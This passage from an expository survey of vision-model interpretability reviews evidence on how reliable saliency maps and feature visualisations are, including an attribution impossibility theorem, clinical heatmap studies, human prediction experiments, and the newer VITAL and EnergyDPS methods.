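Rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and about 0 if the orders are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. Even a precise average score for a method can therefore reveal little about how good its map of a particular photograph is.

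This experiment used one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues offer it only as proof that such inconsistency can occur. By contrast, when Elisha and colleagues compared ten methods on four kinds of network, the overall trends stayed the same whether the filler was black, blurred or noisy.

### Planted cues

Researchers can train a network to rely on a cue they have planted, so that they know some of the pixels a saliency map should mark. The white square in the car photographs was one such cue, and the gradient maps highlighted it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues planted a background cue by placing dogs and birds on different kinds of scenery. The saliency maps they tested could reveal the network's reliance on the background. The maps were much less useful for finding training images with wrong labels, and methods with modified backpropagation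 rules failed to reveal damage to the network's upper layers.

A cue is easier to find for someone who knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on signals planted in medical and dog images, then measured whether explanations would alert a user who did not know about the signal. The methods were ineffective for such a user, especially when the signal was a blurred background. Unlike a tag in a corner, a blur has no obvious location, and a map that highlights the background does not show which of its properties matters.

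The saliency maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the planted signal for networks that did not rely on it, much as the maps of Kim and colleagues highlighted a useless patch of noise. These results support using a map to check a specific suspicion, preferably followed by changing the suspected pixels, but not treating a map that shows nothing suspicious as proof that a network has no shortcuts.

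### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large class of attribution methods cannot be relied on for a common use, predicting how the output would change if an input changed somewhat. An example is predicting whether brightening a watermark on an X-ray would raise the predicted probability of disease. The theorem, which appeared in *PNAS* in 2024, covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, have both properties.

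Two functions of a single input show where the difficulty comes from. Straight lines connect the values in the table, the baseline is 0, and the example to explain is 1:

```
input          0    0.9     1    1.1
function f     0    0.9     1    1.1
function g     0    1.1     1    0.9
```

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the example, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But near the example, raising the input raises f and lowers g. Because the attribution is the same for both functions, it does not show which way the output will move. Changing a function only near the baseline changes the attribution but not the function's behaviour near the example.

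The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the example, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns. A black image usually meets this condition.
- The possible networks include functions with any chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood and a simple, piecewise linear shape outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

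Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of answering "rises" when it does rise, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of answering "falls" when it does fall. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a better combination. The same is true of deciding whether the output depends on the input at all, so a zero attribution does not show that an input is irrelevant.

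#### Does it matter for trained networks?

These are worst-case guarantees, and training might avoid functions like g. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this objection with a proof about a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random. Under certain baselines, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten CNNs on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range, and compared the real changes in output with the attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, and so did the raw gradient and SmoothGrad, which the theorem does not cover. On tabular data with few inputs, the simpler methods sometimes did much better than guessing. The image experiment is a harsh test of saliency maps, because people look at bright regions and rarely at single pixels,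 but the theorem also extends to groups of inputs.

#### What escapes the theorem

The raw gradient reliably identifies sensitivity to small enough changes, because that is what it measures. The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour the usual methods recover exactly. It also does not cover methods that are not complete, such as Grad-CAM, but this does not make them reliable. Complete methods still divide up the output among the inputs, as they were designed to do.

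The most direct escape is to run the network on changed inputs. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

without false alarms. With L = 1, a neighbourhood of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five trials give a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate roughly 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%. Someone who only wants to know the effect of removing the whole watermark needs just one comparison per photograph.

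*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes another solution, scoring groups of features together. It also gives an impossibility result for functions that depend on a single group of correlated features, and argues that this result is more worrying than Bilodeau and colleagues' because the functions are simpler. However, Bilodeau and colleagues describe their own counterexamples as very simple.

### Saliency maps in the clinic

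Doctors might use saliency maps to find disease as well as to check a network. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2022) compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. A second group of radiologists marked the same X-rays as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods at locating findings, but all of them did significantly worse than the second group. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes, and Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

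The coarse grid that limited Grad-CAM on pituitary tumours may partly explain why the maps did poorly on small findings. The networks may also have used evidence outside the outlines, so the results do not prove that the maps were unfaithful. But in either case, a doctor who relied on a map to locate a small lesion would look in the wrong place.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw only a model's predictions, while others also saw heatmaps as explanations. Without the model's help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

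| Model | Change with predictions alone | Change with predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The standard model helped doctors, perhaps slightly more with heatmaps, but the confidence intervals for the two gains overlapped. The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model, although some highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Helping doctors detect such errors is one of the main reasons for showing them heatmaps.

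### Do maps help people judge a classifier?

Experiments outside medicine have also had mixed results. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) recruited 320 lay people and 11 experts for *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*. Participants saw a photograph and the network's label, sometimes with a saliency map, and decided whether the label was correct. On ImageNet, maps were no more effective than showing participants similar training photographs. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, teams of people and AI with saliency maps did worse than the AI alone. Automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with the teams' performance, so a better score is weak evidence that a map will help people.

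*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations on nearly 1,000 participants. Explanations made participants more inclined to believe a prediction even when it was wrong, and they struggled to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In a similar experiment in the debugging study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants mostly judged a network by its predicted labels and failed to identify faulty networks from the maps.

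Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) found clearer benefits in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. More than 1,000 participants studied a classifier's decisions, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted its decisions on new images. This tests whether people have learned how the classifier behaves, rather than whether they trust it. Maps helped when a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background, and some also helped with an unfamiliar leaf-identification task. The maps did not help people understand a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet. In the husky task, one bright region in the background could reveal a rule that applied to many photographs. When a network confuses two similar objects, a map may highlight the right object without showing what about it led to the error.

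## Whether synthesised images explain responses to natural images

Activation maximisation produces an image that excites a unit strongly. This image explains the unit's response to the photographs the network normally processes only if they excite the unit for the same reasons. Researchers have tested this by looking inside the network and by asking people to predict a unit's response to photographs after studying synthesised images.

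### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how Inception v1 processes synthesised and natural images. They studied units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. If an image synthesised for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

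They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and synthesised ten images for each, using the recipe from *Feature Visualization*. In every layer, they then calculated the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images. To compare layers, they put the results on a common scale:

score = (r_synth − r_other) / (r_same − r_other).

Here r_synth is the average correlation between a synthesised image and photographs of its class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_other is the average between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 if the synthesised image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, correlations of 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30 in a layer would give a score of 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1.

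The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a pizza as to those for a synthesised cat. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Synthesised images look very different from photographs, so the low scores might only reflect their unfamiliar style. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with photographs from other datasets, including one that contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets still resembled one another much more than the synthesised images resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the low scores, although the synthesised images may differ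 from ImageNet photographs much more than these datasets do.

The scale also has a weakness, because the correlation compares activations position by position. Photographs of any two classes share things that a synthesised image may lack, such as a main object near the centre. A synthesised image could therefore contain the right features for its class and still score near 0 because its composition is wrong. This could plausibly explain low scores in the early layers, where Geirhos and colleagues accept that edges and textures may differ. It is a less convincing explanation in the later middle layers, whose units respond to parts of objects.

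They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, which is a broad claim to base on one network, one recipe and ten classes. They also describe their check as necessary but not sufficient. If a unit responds only to grass but its synthesised image shows a cow on grass, the image could pass the check and still mislead people into thinking the unit responds to cows.

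Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthesised images mislead, while its accuracy hardly changes. Outside auditors therefore cannot safely rely on these images.

### What the extremes leave open

With its sign reversed, activation maximisation looks for the image with the lowest response instead of the highest. Suppose both searches succeed perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this still guarantees almost nothing about the unit's response to any other image. Two simple functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show why:

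```
input     0     0.5      0.9     1
x         0     0.5      0.9     1
x^10      0     0.001    0.35    1
```

Between 0 and 1, the functions x and x^10 have the same minimum at 0 and the same maximum at 1. At 0.9, however, x is close to its maximum, while x^10 is closer to its minimum. Someone who knew only the extremes could not tell the two functions apart.

The theorem applies to any rule for making a prediction from the extremes. One such rule is to guess the value midway between the highest and lowest responses, which is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error without further knowledge of the function.

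The proof uses two functions with the same extremes. One stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme points and then climbs to its maximum. The other reaches its maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At that point, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A neural network can represent both functions exactly.

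Knowing more about the function helps only if the knowledge is very restrictive:

| What people know about the function | Can they reliably estimate its value? | Can they tell whether it is nearer its maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| It is a neural network, even a trained one | no | no |
| It consists of linear pieces | no | no |
| It only rises or only falls | no | no |
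| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | no | no |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | no | only if the limit is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | no | no |
| It is linear, with one input | yes | yes |
| It is constant | yes | yes |

The functions x and x^10 are both increasing and convex, so they also show why neither property is enough. Even linearity is not always enough when there are several inputs. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both 1 at (1, 0) and both 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. A "no" in the table means no guarantee, so people may still be able to work out some functions of that kind.

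A unit deep inside a CNN depends on thousands of pixels, so neither of the rows with two positive answers describes it. The same reasoning applies to the photographs that excite a unit most, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ nearby. The theorem is therefore a reason to be cautious about relying on extreme responses, whether the images are synthesised or natural.

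### Can people predict a unit's response?

Experiments with people can show whether the pictures help explain units in trained networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images that strongly excited a unit in Inception v1 and nine that had the opposite effect. Participants then saw two new photographs, one that produced a very high response in the unit and one that produced a very low response, and had to choose the one that excited it more.

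The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time after seeing synthesised images and 92% after seeing natural ones, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Without any reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. They also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images.

A follow-up with 23 people ruled out some possible explanations. Participants who knew about CNNs did no better than those who did not. With only one reference image, natural images still had the advantage, at 73% against about 65% for synthesised ones. In the main experiment, units that looked easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, so flattering examples in publications are probably not the main problem.

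The comparison may seem to favour natural reference images, because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mostly meant to cover a unit's behaviour on natural images. That is a good answer, but it does not show how the participants succeeded. If all nine reference images show dogs, people can choose the photograph of a dog without knowing whether the unit responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole head.

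#### Covering part of the photograph

*Feature Visualization* argues that synthesised images have an advantage because optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely occurs alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph, one with a plain square placed where it lowered the unit's response most and the other with the square where it lowered the response least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

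The experiment had 323 online participants, each of whom saw only one kind of reference image. The two lead researchers also did the task.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs (2020) | Choosing between two covered copies (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | near chance | 60% |
| Synthesised | 82% | about 67% |
| Natural | 92% | 66–67% |
| Natural and synthesised together | not tested | 66–67% |

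*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The synthesised images had a utility of about 30 percentage points in the earlier task but only about 7 in the later one. They had no significant advantage over photographs, even though the later task tested exactly what they are supposed to be good at.

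Participants could have achieved some of the remaining accuracy without knowing anything about the unit. Always choosing the copy whose square hid less of the main object would have been right about 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. The two researchers scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so careless answers do not explain the low scores.

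The square had a fixed size and could not isolate small features precisely. People tended to do better when the two copies differed more in their effect on the unit. A finer test might therefore show a larger benefit, but it would support the claim about causes only if the benefit were larger for synthesised images than for photographs.

### Larger networks are no easier to understand

Both experiments used Inception v1, an old and small network. Larger networks might be easier to understand because they have room to give each feature its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task for nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million images. The experiment covered 767 units and collected more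 than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

None of the networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Accuracy with natural images was around 80% across the networks, and synthesised images were always less helpful. Synthesised images worked better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but natural images were still much more useful for both.

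Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of responses instead of those with the most extreme responses. People's accuracy fell almost to chance with synthesised images and also fell sharply with natural images, so neither kind gave them a good understanding of how the unit behaves below its peak. This is the difficulty illustrated by x and x^10, but in trained networks.

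The harder photographs might have excited the units for different reasons from the reference images, which would have made the task unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the distribution of responses, but it tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest responses. This makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out, because a unit can respond to two unrelated things without producing two peaks.

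### Worst cases and trained units

This theorem, like the impossibility theorem for attribution methods, concerns the worst case. Training might rarely produce the functions that Geirhos and colleagues use as counterexamples. They reply that these functions are simple enough for a network to learn, but acknowledge that nobody knows how often training produces them.

They also discuss why people could predict responses in Borowski and colleagues' experiment even though the theorem does not guarantee it. A person's way of interpreting the pictures may happen to suit a particular unit. But for every function it suits, there is another with the same extremes that it does not suit, and people cannot tell in advance which one they have.

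This reply is correct but gives too little weight to the experiments. The researchers sampled many of their units at random from trained networks, so above-chance accuracy is evidence that people's interpretations of the synthesised images fit trained units fairly often. The near-chance result at the 99th percentile is a stronger reason for caution, because it shows that the images help little once the responses are less extreme.

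If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, people should do better with units that behave more like linear functions. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units in Inception v1, using the results of the 2023 experiment. They started from photographs that excited each unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step of activation maximisation to the next. People were more accurate on units whose gradients changed direction less, with a correlation of −0.36 between the size of the change and accuracy. This relationship held only for the first few steps, and another measure of linearity was unrelated to accuracy.

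### Exploring and confirming

Defenders of synthesised images can also reply that the images are meant to suggest ideas. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise researchers to combine them with other methods, including natural examples.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) studies concept activation vectors, directions in a layer's activations that correspond to a concept such as "car" or "cat". The images synthesised for these directions contained exaggerated features of the concepts and were consistent with the natural examples. This agreement supports the interpretation of the directions as those concepts, but it would be weak evidence on its own, because someone who has just seen photographs of cats is likely to find a cat in an ambiguous image.

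Showing natural examples alongside synthesised images is sensible but does not solve the problem. In the 2021 experiment, five photographs and four synthesised images together helped people no more than either kind alone. Natural examples would pass the layer-by-layer check by definition, but they do not show which part of each photograph the unit responds to.

Synthesised images can also be useful without explaining anything to a viewer. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes a model that predicts people's brain activity from a network's activations. Images optimised to raise the predicted activity of a brain region reliably raised its measured activity in a scanner. The images are therefore effective stimuli, but this result does not show that the same features drive the region's responses to everyday scenes.

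### Methods that aim for typical images

Newer methods try to avoid extreme images altogether. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, start with photographs of a class, or with image patches that strongly excite an inner unit. They then synthesise an image whose activations have a similar distribution to those of the reference images. To compare two sets of activations, the method sorts both and matches the values by rank:

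```
synthesised image    0   7   3
reference image      4   1   9
target               1   9   4
```

The method moves each value in the synthesised image towards the value of the same rank in the reference, starting with the smallest. The positions can differ, so the method does not have to copy the photograph's layout. It also discourages the repetitive patterns common in other synthesised images, because a feature that covers the whole image would produce too many high activations. For inner units, the method uses LRP to give less weight to features that occur in the reference images but do not contribute to the unit's response, such as grass behind a bird.

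The resulting images are much easier to recognise. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. MACO's figure can be low even though it maximises the class's logit, because another class's logit can rise further. CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, recognised the class in 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's images higher and described their content more accurately.

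These results show that people can tell what the images depict, not that they can predict a unit's response to a new photograph. For inner units, participants rated how closely the synthesised image matched the reference patches. A close match means the image summarises the patches well, but people could look at the patches instead. VITAL might do better than older methods on Geirhos and colleagues' check, but this would be less independent evidence, because Görgün and colleagues designed VITAL to optimise the similarity of intermediate activations.

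#### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a single best image is bound to be unrepresentative. They prefer to draw samples from a distribution that favours images with strong responses but still takes account of how common each kind of image is:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x)).

Here p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is the response, and β sets how strongly the method favours high responses. Suppose there are only three kinds of image:

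| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Response | Share of samples with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | 43% |
| B | 9% | 2 | 31% |
| C | 1% | 4 | 26% |

Activation maximisation would show only C. The samples also include B, which excites the unit less but is nine times as common. Zhou and colleagues prove that, among distributions with the same average response, the one these samples come from is the closest to the distribution of natural images. Their method, EnergyDPS, approximates this distribution by steering a diffusion model with the gradient of the unit's response.

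They tested it on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model, which they found using a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four images without knowing which method had produced them, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set showed a common idea. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO. The raters also described the EnergyDPS images more consistently.

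This study was small and did not include natural photographs, which had outperformed synthesised images in the earlier experiments. The raters also did not have to predict any responses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can favour plausible scenes and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model. Similarly, MACO cannot produce an image made entirely of fine stripes.
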